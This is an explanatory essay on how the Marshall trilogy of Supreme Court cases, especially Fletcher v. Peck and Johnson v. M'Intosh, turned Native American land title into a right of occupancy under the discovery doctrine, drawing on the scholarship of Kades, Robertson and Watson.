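# The Marshall Trilogy and the Reduction of Native American Title to a Right of Occupancy

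## What rights in land did Native nations have in American law before 1823?

The Marshall trilogy refers to three United States Supreme Court decisions, *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) and *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832). Chief Justice John Marshall wrote the leading opinion in each. Together, the cases defined a Native nation's right in the land it lived on as a right of occupancy, which lawyers also call Indian title or aboriginal title. The nation could rightfully possess and use its land, but it could transfer full title only to the government, and only the government could end its occupancy. American courts still apply that rule. People debating artificial intelligence have also raised it as a possible precedent for human property in a society run by AI systems.

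The Court stated the rule in the ordinary terms of land sales, and a single plot can illustrate nearly all of them. On May 14, 1803, John Peck of Massachusetts sold Robert Fletcher of New Hampshire 15,000 acres for $3,000, or twenty cents an acre. The pleadings in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) describe the land as an unmarked share of a strip less than five miles deep, which ran from the Mississippi River east to the Tombigbee, across what is now Mississippi and into Alabama.

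Fletcher wanted to buy the land in fee simple, the fullest form of ownership in the common law. A fee simple lasts indefinitely, and its holder can sell it, give it away or leave it to heirs. Title is a legal right that does not require possession, meaning actual occupation of the land, so Fletcher could hold title to acres he had never seen while other people hunted and farmed there. If he thought they had no right to stay, he could sue for ejectment, the action by which a person claiming better title removes someone from land.

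To win such a suit he would need a chain of title, the series of transfers from the first owner to himself. His included five private sales, all within eight years. It went back through Peck, Oliver Phelps, Nathaniel Prime and James Greenleaf to a group of speculators who called themselves the Georgia Company. The Company's right rested on a land patent, the document by which a government first grants public land to a private owner. The governor of Georgia had signed the patent on January 13, 1795, and it was the earliest document in the chain.

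Georgia had not bought the strip from the people who lived there. Most of it was Choctaw country, though the nation's name does not appear in the report of the case. Peck partly acknowledged this in his deed, which included a promise that Georgia had owned the soil "subject only to the extinguishment of part of the Indian title thereon." Extinguishment occurs when the sovereign ends a right of occupancy through purchase, treaty, war or statute. Until then, Georgia claimed at least a preemption right, the exclusive right to buy the land if its Native holders chose to sell. It was hard to say in 1803 whether the state had any greater right, because two centuries of practice supported both answers.

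### Purchase, proclamation and conquest

English colonists commonly bought land from Native people by deed, either privately or for a colony, and often under royal charters that had already granted the same land. In June 1732, for example, George II granted Georgia's trustees most of the land between the Savannah and Altamaha rivers, and westward from there to the Pacific. According to the jury's finding in the Supreme Court's report, James Oglethorpe, acting for the trustees, then made a treaty with some of the inhabitants and bought "their native rights to parts of said territory." Lawyers could interpret such a purchase in two ways, and did not have to choose between them as long as purchases went smoothly. The colonists may have been buying the land from its owners, in which case the charter served only to keep rival buyers away. Or the Crown may already have owned the land, and the colonists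 were paying to remove a lesser claim.

*250th Anniversary of the Royal Proclamation of 1763*, published by the Canadian government department Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada, reprints the proclamation of October 7, 1763. In it, George III complained of "great Frauds and Abuses" in land purchases. He forbade his governors, for the time being, to grant any land beyond the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic. He also forbade his subjects to buy land or settle there without his permission, and ordered anyone already living there to leave. Fletcher's strip lay west of this line. Inside the settled colonies, too, no private person could buy land reserved to a Native nation. If the nation wished to sell, a governor would buy the land for the Crown at a public meeting of the nation.

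The Proclamation protected Native nations' possession of their land but left open who owned the soil. The King ordered settlers off land that had not been purchased and limited purchases to land its holders were willing to sell. These terms partly support the Canadian department's description of the Proclamation as the first public recognition of First Nations' rights to lands and title. But the King described the land as parts of "Our Dominions" that he had reserved to the nations as hunting grounds, and he closed the western country to settlement only "for the present."

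The United States acquired the Crown's land claims through the Revolution. In the peace treaty of 1783, to which no Native nation was a party, the King gave up his "propriety and territorial rights" in the United States. Congress's commissioners told the nations that had sided with Britain that they had lost the war too, and that the United States therefore held their country by conquest and could decide which part of it to leave them. On that basis, the commissioners dictated boundaries to the Iroquois at Fort Stanwix in 1784, and to the Wyandot, the Delaware and others at Fort McIntosh in 1785.

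The conquest theory failed in practice. The nations of the Ohio country rejected it and fought the settlers who came in under it, and Congress could not pay for the war needed to enforce it. In the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, Congress promised not to take Native land without consent, while allowing for "just and lawful wars." Henry Knox, head of the War Department, advised George Washington in 1789 that the Indians possessed the right of the soil as its prior occupants. That August, according to a report of the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Congress appropriated $20,000 for treaty negotiations. Georgia's spending also suggests that it was not dealing with conquered peoples. In 1788 it had asked Congress to credit it with more than $171,000 spent "in quieting the minds of the Indians, and resisting their hostilities."

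Congress then wrote the practice of purchase into law in *An Act to regulate trade and intercourse with the Indian tribes* (1790). Section 4 voided every sale of land by Native individuals or nations unless it was made "at some public treaty, held under the authority of the United States." The rule applied to private buyers and to states, even those with the preemption right. Georgia might hold the exclusive right to buy land, but it could not use that right until the federal government called a treaty. Section 5 made citizens punishable for crimes and trespasses in any "territory belonging to any nation or tribe of Indians."

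The act was temporary, but Congress kept replacing it. The March 1793 version, excerpted in the Papers of the War Department, made unauthorized dealing in Native land a misdemeanor punishable by fine and imprisonment, and Congress passed a further act in 1802. Regulating land sales presupposed that Native sellers had some right in the land, but the 1790 act did not define that right.

State governments, meanwhile, kept granting land that nobody had yet bought from the Native nations. In *Marshall v. Clark* (1791), Thomas Marshall, the future Chief Justice's father, challenged a Virginia grant to the soldier George Rogers Clark on the ground that Native title still covered the land. Virginia's highest court upheld the grant but held that the grantee bore the risk of the Native claim and would have to yield if it proved valid. Courts in Pennsylvania and Tennessee soon ruled the same way. Such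 grants were commonly understood to leave the nation as owner of its land and to give the grantee the state's promise to transfer the land if the state ever acquired it. In *Strother v. Cathey* (1807), North Carolina's highest court held instead that the state already owned the fee and the nation had only a right to occupy.

### The Yazoo lands and *Fletcher v. Peck*

Fletcher's land was part of the Yazoo lands, which covered much of present-day Mississippi and Alabama and which Georgia's legislature sold to four companies by an act of January 7, 1795. The Georgia Company bought its tract for $250,000, with a fifth down. Fletcher's pleadings alleged that the company's founders had promised legislators shares in the land in return for their votes. On February 13, 1796, a new legislature declared the sale void. It ordered officials to expunge the deeds from the public records, barred Georgia's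 courts from admitting them as proof of title, and for eight months offered refunds from whatever purchase money was still in the treasury. Two weeks after the sale was declared void, Prime sold the strip to Phelps.

When Peck sold the land to Fletcher, he promised in writing that the legislature had been entitled to sell it, that Georgia's title had passed down to him, that no later legislature had impaired that title, and that Georgia had been "legally seised in fee" of the soil. Fletcher sued him on all four promises in a friendly suit in which no Native nation took part. The civic education group Constituting America explains in *Fletcher v. Peck (1810)* that Fletcher could gain only by losing, because defeat would confirm that his title was good. The Eleventh Amendment prevented a suit against Georgia in federal court, and the repeal act barred the Yazoo claims from Georgia's own courts,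 so a private suit was the only way to bring the repeal before a judge. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, notes in its own *Fletcher v. Peck* that Marshall was somewhat reluctant to hear what looked like a "feigned" case.

In *Fletcher v. Peck*, the judges of the U.S. Supreme Court all agreed that Georgia's repeal could not take the land back from a buyer who had paid for it without notice of the fraud. Marshall declined to look into the bribery in a suit between two private persons. He reasoned that a grant is a contract that the parties have already carried out, and that it implies a promise by the grantor not to claim the thing again. The Constitution forbids the states to pass any law "impairing the obligation of contracts," and those words do not exempt a state's own contracts. Marshall also worried that if a legislature could put itself above the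 ordinary rules of property, "the same power may divest any other individual of his lands."

The remaining promise was that Georgia had been seised in fee. Seisin is an old common-law term for the possession that goes with ownership, and it does not depend on living on the land. A landlord who leases out a farm remains seised of it while the tenant works the fields. To be seised in fee is to have seisin of land as its owner in fee simple. The question was how Georgia could have been seised in fee of the strip while a Native nation occupied and governed it.

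Luther Martin, for Fletcher, argued that Georgia had no interest in the western lands that it could sell. He said that the Crown had separated those lands from Georgia in the Proclamation of 1763, and that the Crown's preemption right had later passed to the United States. Georgia therefore had only the chance that the federal government would buy the lands for the state's benefit, and "a mere possibility cannot be sold or granted." Marshall rejected the first point, reading the Proclamation as a temporary halt to settlement that did not change Georgia's boundaries.

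John Quincy Adams, Robert Goodloe Harper and Joseph Story represented Peck over the two rounds of argument in Fletcher v. Peck. When the justices asked what Georgia had owned, Peck's lawyers replied that Indian title was "a mere occupancy for the purpose of hunting," and that its holders had no notion of property in the soil. They cited Vattel, Montesquieu and Adam Smith, three European authors who had never been to North America and who wrongly supposed that its peoples did not farm. They also argued that the colonists had conquered the country and had let the conquered tribes stay on part of it until the colonists wanted the land themselves. The federal government had stopped acting on that theory some twenty years earlier, but Peck's lawyers revived it as an argument about ownership.

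Marshall addressed Indian title in two sentences at the very end of his opinion in *Fletcher v. Peck*. He reported doubts about whether a state could be seised in fee of land under Indian title, and whether a ruling that it could might let the state's grantee bring ejectment despite that title. The majority thought Indian title "certainly to be respected by all courts, until it be legitimately extinguished," but not "absolutely repugnant to seisin in fee on the part of the state." Marshall gave no reasons. He endorsed neither the hunting argument nor the conquest argument, and he did not explain who could extinguish Indian title or how. Given the doubt about ejectment, his statement that courts must respect Indian title seems to mean that Fletcher could not use his deed to evict anybody, though Marshall never quite said so.

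Justice William Johnson did give reasons. He agreed that a state cannot revoke its grants, but based this on "the reason and nature of things" rather than on the Constitution's contract clause. He dissented on whether Georgia held the fee. He observed that some Native nations had submitted to state law, some had accepted by treaty that they existed at a state's will, and others kept a limited sovereignty and the absolute ownership of their soil. He put the nations west of Georgia in the last group. As evidence, he cited the fact that the United States had made treaties with them as independent peoples, kept intruders off their territory, and acquired their land by buying it.

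A fee simple is complete ownership, so the common law does not allow a second fee simple to take effect after the first. If the nations owned their land absolutely, Johnson reasoned, Georgia could not also hold it in fee simple. The state had "nothing more than a power to acquire a fee-simple by purchase," and only when the owners chose to sell. In Johnson's view, the ban on other buyers did not change this, because it only kept out competing buyers. Georgia's patent could therefore operate only as a promise to convey the land later. The argument is rather strong, but it depends on the premise of absolute ownership, which the majority evidently did not share. Johnson's position was also less protective than it may sound, because he counted conquest as well as purchase among the lawful ways to acquire the land.

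The majority and Johnson disagreed about who owned the strip in fee. In the majority's view, Fletcher already did, and a treaty with the Choctaw would only remove a burden on his title. Johnson thought the Choctaw owned the fee, which left Fletcher with a promise about land that might never be sold.

The judgment in Fletcher v. Peck protected purchasers from the legislature and also recognized Georgia's fee title to land that Native nations still held. Marshall held that the state could not revoke Fletcher's title, although the chain of title was only fifteen years old and, if Fletcher's own pleadings were right, began in bribery. He read the contract clause as protecting titles that began with a grant. A Native nation whose possession was older than any grant had no Georgia patent to rely on, and the Court considered its land only as a possible defect in someone else's title.

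Georgia ceded its western claims to the United States in 1802, and in 1814, according to a case summary titled *Fletcher v. Peck*, Congress paid $5 million to settle with the private claimants. Marshall's two sentences still mattered after the settlement. In 1815, during argument in another land case, he asked a lawyer whether a state's land grant was valid before Native title was extinguished, and Justice Joseph Story interrupted to say that *Fletcher v. Peck* had decided the question. Story had argued that case for Peck before joining the Court. He was still a justice in 1823, when the Court held in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that American courts would not uphold titles that private buyers had acquired from Native nations.

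## What did Johnson v. M'Intosh decide, and how did Marshall reach it?

The plaintiffs in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) claimed land that their predecessors had bought directly from two Native nations, but no government had ever granted it to them. In *Fletcher v. Peck*, by contrast, the buyer's title came from a state that had not bought the land from its Native holders.

The U.S. Supreme Court's report of *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh* opens with twenty-four facts that both sides had agreed on. On July 5, 1773, at Kaskaskia, a British military post near the Mississippi, chiefs of the Illinois nation deeded two tracts of land to the trader William Murray and twenty-one partners. On October 18, 1775, at Vincennes on the Wabash River, Piankeshaw chiefs deeded two more to Louis Viviat and nineteen partners, including Lord Dunmore, the governor of Virginia, and Thomas Johnson of Maryland,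 who later sat briefly on the Supreme Court. The buyers paid at least $24,000 for the first purchase and $31,000 for the second. Each time, the parties negotiated in public for a month, with interpreters.

The Proclamation of 1763 had forbidden private purchases in this region, and British officials at Kaskaskia warned Murray about the rules. The buyers hedged by having each deed convey the land either to them or to George III for their benefit, "by whichever of those tenures they might most legally hold."

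The buyers had organized as the Illinois Company and the Wabash Company, but the Revolution kept them from taking possession. Virginia, which claimed the region under its charter, refused to recognize the deeds. In 1779 its legislature declared that no private person had ever had a right to buy land there from a Native nation. The companies merged that year and petitioned Congress repeatedly between 1781 and 1816, at times offering it as much as three quarters of the land if it would confirm their title to the rest. Albert Gallatin, the Secretary of the Treasury, wrote in 1805 that he had "never heard of a more frivolous claim," and Congress never confirmed their title.

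Meanwhile, the United States was buying the same land by treaty. Blake Watson points out in *Buying America from the Indians* that the Piankeshaw deeded their land twice, to the speculators in 1775 and to the United States about thirty years later. The government then sold it to settlers and land dealers. William M'Intosh, one of the largest dealers, received a patent for 11,560 acres in Illinois on July 20, 1818. The parties agreed that these acres lay inside the second Piankeshaw tract.

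Thomas Johnson died in 1819 and left his share of the Wabash purchase to his son Joshua Johnson and his grandson Thomas J. Graham. The heirs sued M'Intosh in ejectment. They could sue in federal court because they were citizens of Maryland and he was a citizen of Illinois. *Whose America?*, a review of a book on the case, describes federal court as the companies' last resort. The district court in Illinois ruled for M'Intosh without an opinion, and the heirs took the case to the Supreme Court.

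Robert Goodloe Harper, the executor of Johnson's will, argued for the heirs alongside Daniel Webster. In *Fletcher v. Peck*, Harper had been on the side that called Indian title a mere occupancy for hunting, but the heirs could win only if the Native nations had been able to sell the land itself. The Court heard four days of argument in February 1823 and ruled unanimously for M'Intosh nine days later.

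### An arranged lawsuit

The two sides probably did not claim the same land. The legal scholar Eric Kades mapped the tracts in the companies' deeds against M'Intosh's purchases, which the district court's records list individually, and found no overlap. If he is right, the parties' agreed statement of where M'Intosh's land lay was false, and the heirs had nothing to gain from suing him except a ruling. The map may be somewhat inaccurate because the deeds measured land in leagues from the mouths of creeks, but M'Intosh's conduct also suggests that he cooperated with the heirs. He contested none of the facts, consented to the appeal although he had won, and waived his right to make the heirs post a bond.

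The amount of land at stake made a ruling worth having. Winnifred Fallers Sullivan, in *A History of America*, puts it at 43,000 square miles, whereas M'Intosh's patent covered about eighteen.

Lindsay Robertson, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, found further evidence of an arrangement in the companies' complete corporate records. In the Mapping the Doctrine of Discovery Podcast's *The Backstory of Johnson v. M'intosh with Lindsay Robertson*, he describes tracing them to a Pennsylvania family descended from the companies' last secretary. He based his book *Conquest by Law* (2005) on these records. According to Robertson, they show collusion, feigned pleadings and paid agents in Congress. Federal courts may decide only real disputes, and he notes that those courts no longer permitted feigned pleadings by the time of this suit.

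Robertson says the companies wanted an answer to one question, whether the Proclamation of 1763 had been valid under the British constitution. They thought they had a good chance of winning because resentment of the Proclamation had helped cause the Revolution, and several of the justices had fought in the Revolution.

Although nobody represented the Illinois or the Piankeshaw, the parties agreed that the nations had been "absolute owners and proprietors of the soil" and had owed allegiance to no European state. The heirs needed a strong statement of Native ownership, and M'Intosh did not object. The parties also agreed that the chiefs had spoken for the whole of each nation, although the historian Richard White concluded that other Piankeshaw, and the neighboring Wea, had not consented to the 1775 sale.

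Marshall accepted that the chiefs had authority and that their nations were "in rightful possession of the land they sold," but not that they were its absolute owners. Ownership is a conclusion of law rather than a fact litigants can agree on, so Marshall evidently felt free to decide it himself.

### From discovery to a right of occupancy

Marshall first chose the law that would govern the case. Title to lands, he wrote, depends "entirely on the law of the nation in which they lie." The Court therefore had to consider the principles the American government had adopted as well as "principles of abstract justice." This choice decided much of the case. On the agreed facts, the land lay in the territory of independent nations when the companies bought it, so the law of the place could have meant Illinois and Piankeshaw law. Marshall instead asked whether the heirs had a title that "the courts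 of this country" could sustain.

Marshall then set out the discovery doctrine. The European powers all wanted American land, and they accepted a common rule to avoid fighting over it. Discovery gave title to the government whose subjects made it, "against all other European governments," and that government could complete its title by taking possession. Only that government could acquire the land from the inhabitants. At this point in the opinion, the rule bound only Europeans in their dealings with one another.

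Marshall wrote that the inhabitants occupied the soil rightfully, had "a legal as well as just claim to retain possession," and could use the land as they saw fit. But discovery had diminished their sovereignty and taken away their power to sell to whomever they pleased. The European states claimed "ultimate dominion" for themselves, which included a power to grant land while Native nations still lived on it. Such a grant conveyed title "subject only to the Indian right of occupancy."

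These limits on the inhabitants do not follow from an agreement among Europeans. A rule that keeps France from buying land in England's sphere does not determine whether an Englishman may buy there, much less who owns the soil before anyone has bought it. France accepted the rule among Europeans but sometimes let its own colonists in the Illinois country buy directly from Native people. Marshall recognized that relations between the discoverer and the inhabitants were a separate matter, so he needed to show how England and its colonies had handled them. He spent nearly half the opinion on that history.

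Marshall's main evidence was the royal charters. In 1496 Henry VII authorized the Cabots to claim countries "then unknown to all Christian people," which Marshall read as a claim to take possession despite the people already living there. In 1609 James I granted the Virginia Company land from sea to sea "in absolute property." Later grants created New England, New York, New Jersey and the Carolinas. Marshall concluded that the Crown had granted "our whole country" while Native people still occupied it. Because the charters expressly conveyed the soil, he refused to read them as grants of political power alone. He added that nobody had ever objected that such a grant conveyed nothing because the Indians held title.

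Marshall also drew examples from treaties between European states. In 1763 France ceded the country east of the Mississippi to Britain, although Native nations occupied much of it, and Britain gave up its claims west of the river without possessing "a foot of land" there. Both governments evidently thought they were trading something of value. But the treaty is evidence only of what European governments claimed against each other. No Native nation signed it, and France could have ceded an exclusive right to buy land from Native nations just as easily as ownership of the land.

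In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, the heirs' lawyers pointed out that many New England landowners held their land under Native deeds. Marshall replied that civil war in England had kept the Crown from interfering, that long possession had since made those titles safe, and that he knew of no court decision in their favor. The heirs also cited an opinion by two English law officers, Pratt and Yorke, that buyers from "Indian princes or governments" needed no royal patent. Speculators had relied on a version of it in the 1770s. Marshall concluded, correctly, that the opinion concerned India, partly because Americans spoke of sachems and tribes and did not call Native leaders "princes."

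Historians have also criticized the rest of Marshall's account. He claimed "universal recognition" for his principles, but Watson (2006), in *John Marshall and Indian Land Rights*, argues that many colonists regarded Native people as the true owners of their land, with full power to keep or sell it. Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, held that Europeans could justly occupy land only by purchase, and New Jersey settlers with Native deeds defended the same view in the eighteenth century. The Legal History Blog (2010) traces the opinion's historical passages to Marshall's biography of George Washington and reports that three recent studies found his colonial history badly inadequate. Robertson notes that Marshall gave no citations for his account of British practice.

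Marshall wrote that the 1783 peace treaty transferred Britain's powers of government and its "right to soil" to the states. Virginia ceded its claim north of the Ohio River to the United States in 1784. The American governments therefore held the Crown's former rights, including the exclusive power to end the Native right of occupancy "either by purchase or by conquest."

Marshall also argued that two parties cannot hold absolute title to the same land at once. That premise does not settle which party holds it, so he relied on the history of grants. Governments had always granted land that Native nations occupied, he reasoned, so the government must hold the absolute title and the Native nations could not. Justice William Johnson had used the same premise about absolute title in *Fletcher v. Peck* to deny that Georgia held the fee. Johnson was still on the Court in 1823 and did not dissent.

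The right of occupancy still limited what the holder of a government grant could do. Marshall compared it to a lease for years, under which the landlord still owns the land in fee, and wrote that it "might as effectually bar an ejectment." A person with a patent to occupied land could not use it to evict the nation living there, a point Marshall had left unclear in Fletcher v. Peck (1810).

Finally, Marshall turned to conquest. He declined to decide whether farmers have a right to expel hunters, because "conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny." He wrote that Britain had asserted title to the land and a limited sovereignty over its inhabitants, and had established these claims "by the sword" as far west as the Mississippi. But the only conquest of that country he had described up to that point was Britain's defeat of France, and the parties to the case had agreed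 that the Native nations there remained free and independent afterwards.

Conquest alone would not have defeated the heirs' claim. Marshall acknowledged that a conqueror should normally leave the property rights of the conquered "unimpaired," and a nation that kept those rights could have sold its land. He avoided this result by claiming that Native people were an exception. He called them "fierce savages" who lived by war and hunting and could neither mix with the settlers nor live under their government as a distinct people. Leaving them in possession, he argued, would "leave the country a wilderness." He had refused to rule on the hunting argument as a matter of principle, but he relied on it here as "some excuse, if not justification." None of the agreed facts supported it. The United States had also acquired this very land through treaties with the nations, which is hard to reconcile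 with the claim that governments could not deal with them as distinct peoples.

*Property and Empire*, an article on the opinion's debt to colonial law, describes how imperial jurists worked with two bodies of law and reserved one for relations among "civilized" nations. Marshall took the ordinary law of conquest from that body, then held that it did not apply to Native Americans.

### Two shorter routes to the same result

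Marshall gave two more reasons for ruling against the heirs, and neither required a theory of discovery. The first, which he introduced as "another view" of the question, was that even if a private person could buy land from a Native nation, he would get only what the nation could give, a piece of its territory held under its own law. As far as the land is concerned, such a buyer "incorporates himself with them." If the nation later took the land back and disposed of it differently, American courts would have no power to protect him.

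Marshall thought the Illinois and the Piankeshaw had annulled their sales to the companies. They went on using the land as their own after the sales and then ceded it to the United States by treaty, without reserving the companies' tracts. He took this as "a fair presumption that they considered" the earlier grant "as of no validity." The heirs' title therefore came from sellers who had since lawfully ceded the same land to the United States.

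This reasoning grants Native nations considerably more authority than the discovery argument does, because it treats each nation as a lawmaker with power over titles in its territory. It would hold even if the Piankeshaw had owned their land absolutely. But it does not establish that the companies lost their titles. Private titles ordinarily survive when territory changes hands, as Marshall's own account of conquest implied. Whether the companies' titles survived depended on Piankeshaw and Illinois law, and no one had offered evidence that either nation's law allowed it to revoke a sale.

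The other reason was the Proclamation of 1763. The heirs argued that the King could not forbid the purchases without Parliament. They cited *Campbell v. Hall*, an English case holding that the King could not tax a conquered province once he had given it a government. Marshall agreed with that decision but thought it irrelevant, because the Crown had lost only the power to tax by proclamation and had always kept the power to withhold land and to restrain encroachments on Native territory. This answered the question that, according to Robertson, the companies had sued to settle.

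The narrow holding of the case, which later courts must follow, is that American courts will not uphold a title that a private person bought from a Native nation without the government's authority. In ejectment, a plaintiff has to prove his own title and cannot win by finding faults in the defendant's. Once the heirs' title failed, the Court did not have to decide whether M'Intosh's was good, or what the Piankeshaw had owned in 1775. Anything Marshall said on those questions was dicta, meaning that it was not needed to decide the case. He did not base the holding on the United States Constitution, and nothing he wrote would have stopped Congress from allowing private purchases by statute.

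It is less clear whether the discovery doctrine was part of the holding or dicta. Robertson considers it unnecessary to the result because the Proclamation was enough, but lawyers often count each independent ground for a judgment as part of the holding, and Marshall put discovery first. Robertson's analysis suggests a way to divide the doctrine into two rules. Under the first, the discovering state acquires the underlying title to the land at the moment of discovery. Under the second, the inhabitants can transfer their right of occupancy only to that state. The first rule was the greater loss to the Native nations, but it is more plausibly dicta, because the restriction on sales was enough to defeat the heirs' claim without holding that the Crown had owned the land since discovery.

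The distinction between holding and dicta has had little influence on how people describe the case. The University of Minnesota Law Library's short summary, *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, calls the decision good law and presents the transfer of title by discovery as Marshall's doctrine, without marking any of it as dicta.

### Why Marshall wrote more than the case required

A court could have rejected the heirs' claim in a few pages. That same year, a New York court rejected a Native deed based only on the state's constitution and statutes. Kades suggests that Marshall wanted a rule without loopholes. The Proclamation could not invalidate a purchase made before 1763, and a colonial statute might have lapsed before a sale. The heirs claimed this had happened in Virginia, where a printed marginal note described the old ban on private purchases as repealed. Marshall did not dispute the note, but he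 treated Virginia's 1779 act as confirming a "broad principle which had always been maintained," so a gap in the statutes made no difference.

According to the Legal History Blog, Robertson and the historian Stuart Banner both concluded that Marshall meant to protect state grants of land still under Native title. In *Conquest by Law*, Robertson connects this aim to Virginia's Revolutionary War veterans, to whom the state had promised land in western Kentucky that the Chickasaw still held. Virginia's grants conveyed real title from the start if discovery had already given the state the fee, but they were little more than promises if it had only an exclusive right to buy the land.

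The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, because Marshall did not mention the veterans. But the theory accounts for the parts of the opinion that had no bearing on the heirs' claim. Marshall pointed out that Virginia opened an office to sell land in Kentucky while Native people claimed and possessed "every acre" of it. He also asked whether the American states had "rejected or adopted" the discovery principle. Robertson observes in the Mapping the Doctrine of Discovery Podcast that this question was irrelevant to purchases made under British rule.

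A simpler possibility is that Marshall wanted to supply the reasons he had left out of *Fletcher v. Peck* thirteen years earlier. He wrote in *Johnson* that his ruling on seisin in *Fletcher* "conforms precisely" to the principle of discovery. This is compatible with Robertson's account, because those reasons would have benefited the holders of state grants whatever Marshall's motive.

### The "extravagant" pretension

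Marshall defended the rule as settled law without claiming that it was just. He conceded that "converting the discovery of an inhabited country into conquest" might seem an extravagant claim, and that the ban on free sales by Native nations might be "opposed to natural right." But he reasoned that such a principle "becomes the law of the land and cannot be questioned" if a government has asserted it from the beginning and afterwards sustained it, if the government has acquired and held a country under it, and if "the property of the great mass of the community originates in it."

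Marshall argued partly from the limits of judges' powers. American courts get their authority from the government whose title was in question, and he thought they could not use that authority to declare the government's original claim void. That is a reason for judges not to rule on the claim, but it does not show that the claim was sound, and it would not prevent a legislature from correcting the wrong.

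In the rest of the argument, Marshall appeals to settled expectations. Many people had bought, inherited and built on land whose title went back to a Crown grant, and a ruling against the principle would have put their property in doubt. Common-law courts often reason this way. They let long possession cure a defective title because, at some point, upsetting everyone who has relied on the title does more harm than leaving an old wrong uncorrected. Marshall had just applied that idea to the Native deeds in New England.

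But long possession was a better argument for the Native nations than for the government. According to the agreed facts, the Piankeshaw had possessed their land "from time immemorial," while the Crown had a paper claim to land it did not occupy. Marshall reached the opposite result by considering only the settlers' reliance. He left the Native nations, who had lost property under the discovery principle, out of the "community" whose property originated in it.

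Some scholars say the decision rests on custom. Kades points to Marshall's repeated claims that everyone had understood and uniformly followed the practice of granting occupied land, and to the absence of any statute or constitutional clause that could support the whole rule. *The Myth of Johnson v. M'Intosh* (2004) likewise reads the opinion as guided by custom rather than legal principle, and contrasts this approach with John Locke's theory that people acquire property through labor. On the custom reading, property exists because a society acknowledges it. This reading fits Marshall's language well, but it makes his weak history a more serious problem. If settlers in Rhode Island and New Jersey and the Native people who sold them land all thought the sellers owned it, the custom was less general than he claimed.

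The argument also supports a narrower rule than the one Marshall announced. Many settlers lived on land a government had already bought from its Native holders. The Court could have protected them by holding, as Justice Johnson had proposed in *Fletcher v. Peck*, that a grant of unpurchased land was a promise to convey it later. Only people with grants of land that no government had yet bought needed a rule that the government already owned it.

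The same customs included buying land from Native nations and leaving them in possession until they sold it, and Marshall accepted this part too. He wrote, in a passage quoted at the start of Joseph William Singer's *Indian Title*, that nobody had ever contended "that the Indian title amounted to nothing." The government's ultimate title was "charged with this right of possession."

If the right of occupancy was law because American governments had customarily respected it, its future depended on whether they continued to do so. Marshall wrote that Native nations were "to be protected, indeed, while in peace, in the possession of their lands," but he did not say what a court should do if the government broke the peace or took the land. He wrote that public opinion restrains conquerors in general from oppressing the conquered, and he thought a conqueror could not ignore it "without injury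 to his fame and hazard to his power."

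## How could settlers' titles stay secure while Native title was reduced?

After *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, two parties could hold lawful interests in the same unpurchased land. The government, or anyone it had granted the land to, held the fee, and the Native nation living there held the right of occupancy. The common law already let one person possess land while another owned it and waited for possession. The Court could therefore fit Native nations into ordinary property law without changing the rules settlers used among themselves.

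Suppose that in 1785 a state grants 1,000 acres to a veteran while a Native nation still lives there. The veteran receives fee title at once and can sell it or leave it to his children. He cannot move in, because the nation's occupancy would defeat an action of ejectment, and after 1790 federal law also punishes trespass on the nation's territory. He also cannot pay the nation to leave, because only the government may extinguish its right. The nation can keep using the land and can refuse to sell it.

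In 1818 the nation cedes the land to the United States by treaty for a payment. The veteran has no part in the treaty and owes the nation nothing. Once the nation's occupancy ends, he or his heirs gain the right to possess land they already own, without needing a new deed. They can then bring ejectment against anyone who stays, including members of the nation.

The heirs trace their title to the patent of 1785. The treaty removed a burden on that title, but the title does not derive from the treaty. If the nation later proved the treaty fraudulent, it could reclaim at most its occupancy, and the heirs would still hold the fee. Under Justice William Johnson's view in *Fletcher v. Peck*, by contrast, the fee would have passed from the nation to the government in 1818. The heirs' title would then have depended on a Native sale, so a flaw in the treaty would have made their title defective.

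The federal government normally bought the Native right of occupancy before it surveyed and sold land, so most settlers in federal territory received the fee and possession together. But Congress could also grant land on a very large scale while Native nations still held the right of occupancy. In 1862 it granted the Union Pacific Railroad alternate sections of land along a route that crossed the country of several Plains nations, and it undertook to extinguish their titles as quickly as it could. Part of the line in Nevada still crossed unceded land when the builders finished in 1869.

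### A single source of title

Most American land titles today trace back to a federal patent, as Kades notes in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000). Many older titles begin with a grant from the Crown, a colony or a state. Exceptions include land in the Southwest that owners held under Mexico and the New England titles that began with Native deeds. But across most of the country, a buyer could check a title by tracing it back to a government grant. A rival claimant's deed from a Native nation was not part of that chain, however old it was or however much he had paid for it.

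If courts had accepted Native deeds, a settler family with a valid patent could have lost its farm to someone whose predecessor had bought the same land from a Native nation decades earlier. The courts would then have had to decide which chiefs could sell, what they had meant to sell and where the boundaries lay. After *Johnson*, a court could dismiss the rival claim without answering these questions.

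The court also did not have to ask whether the government had acquired the land justly, because Marshall had ruled that question out for American judges. James Kent, a New York judge whose treatise on American law Kades quotes, dismissed challenges to the rule as "speculative reasonings on abstract rights." Justice Joseph Story could enforce American land titles as a judge while condemning their origin. He joined Marshall's opinion but argued in a speech five years later that the decision violated "natural law and moral right."

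Settlers' titles had also survived changes of government before. According to Marshall, Charles II badly wanted Maine, but its holders sold it to Massachusetts, and the King did not dare contest the colony's right to the soil. The Carolina colonists threw off their proprietors in 1721 and placed themselves under the Crown. One proprietor, Lord Carteret, gave up his share in the government but kept his title to the soil, and the Crown respected it until the Revolution. These cases followed the rule that an owner can lose the power to govern a place and still keep his property there, but Marshall did not extend that rule to Native nations.

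In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), Marshall held that European discovery had already reduced Native title, so neither Congress nor the Court appeared to be taking a fee simple from the Piankeshaw. This avoided an open conflict with the rule protecting vested property, which the Court could still apply as firmly as it had in *Fletcher v. Peck*. A settler had no reason to see the decision as a threat to his farm, since his title came from the government that Marshall had just declared the owner.

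### Lease, life estate and tenancy at will

Marshall's comparison of occupancy to a lease for years explains why the owner of the fee could not evict the nation, but it explains little else. A tenant receives possession from the landlord, usually pays rent and must leave on an agreed date, whereas the nations were there first, paid no rent and had no set date to leave. A tenant can also ordinarily transfer the lease unless its terms forbid it, while a nation could sell only to the government.

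Kades improves the comparison by likening the nations to tenants with a full right to renew their lease. That removes the problem of the end date, but the comparison is still imperfect because an ordinary landlord has no right to end a lease by conquest.

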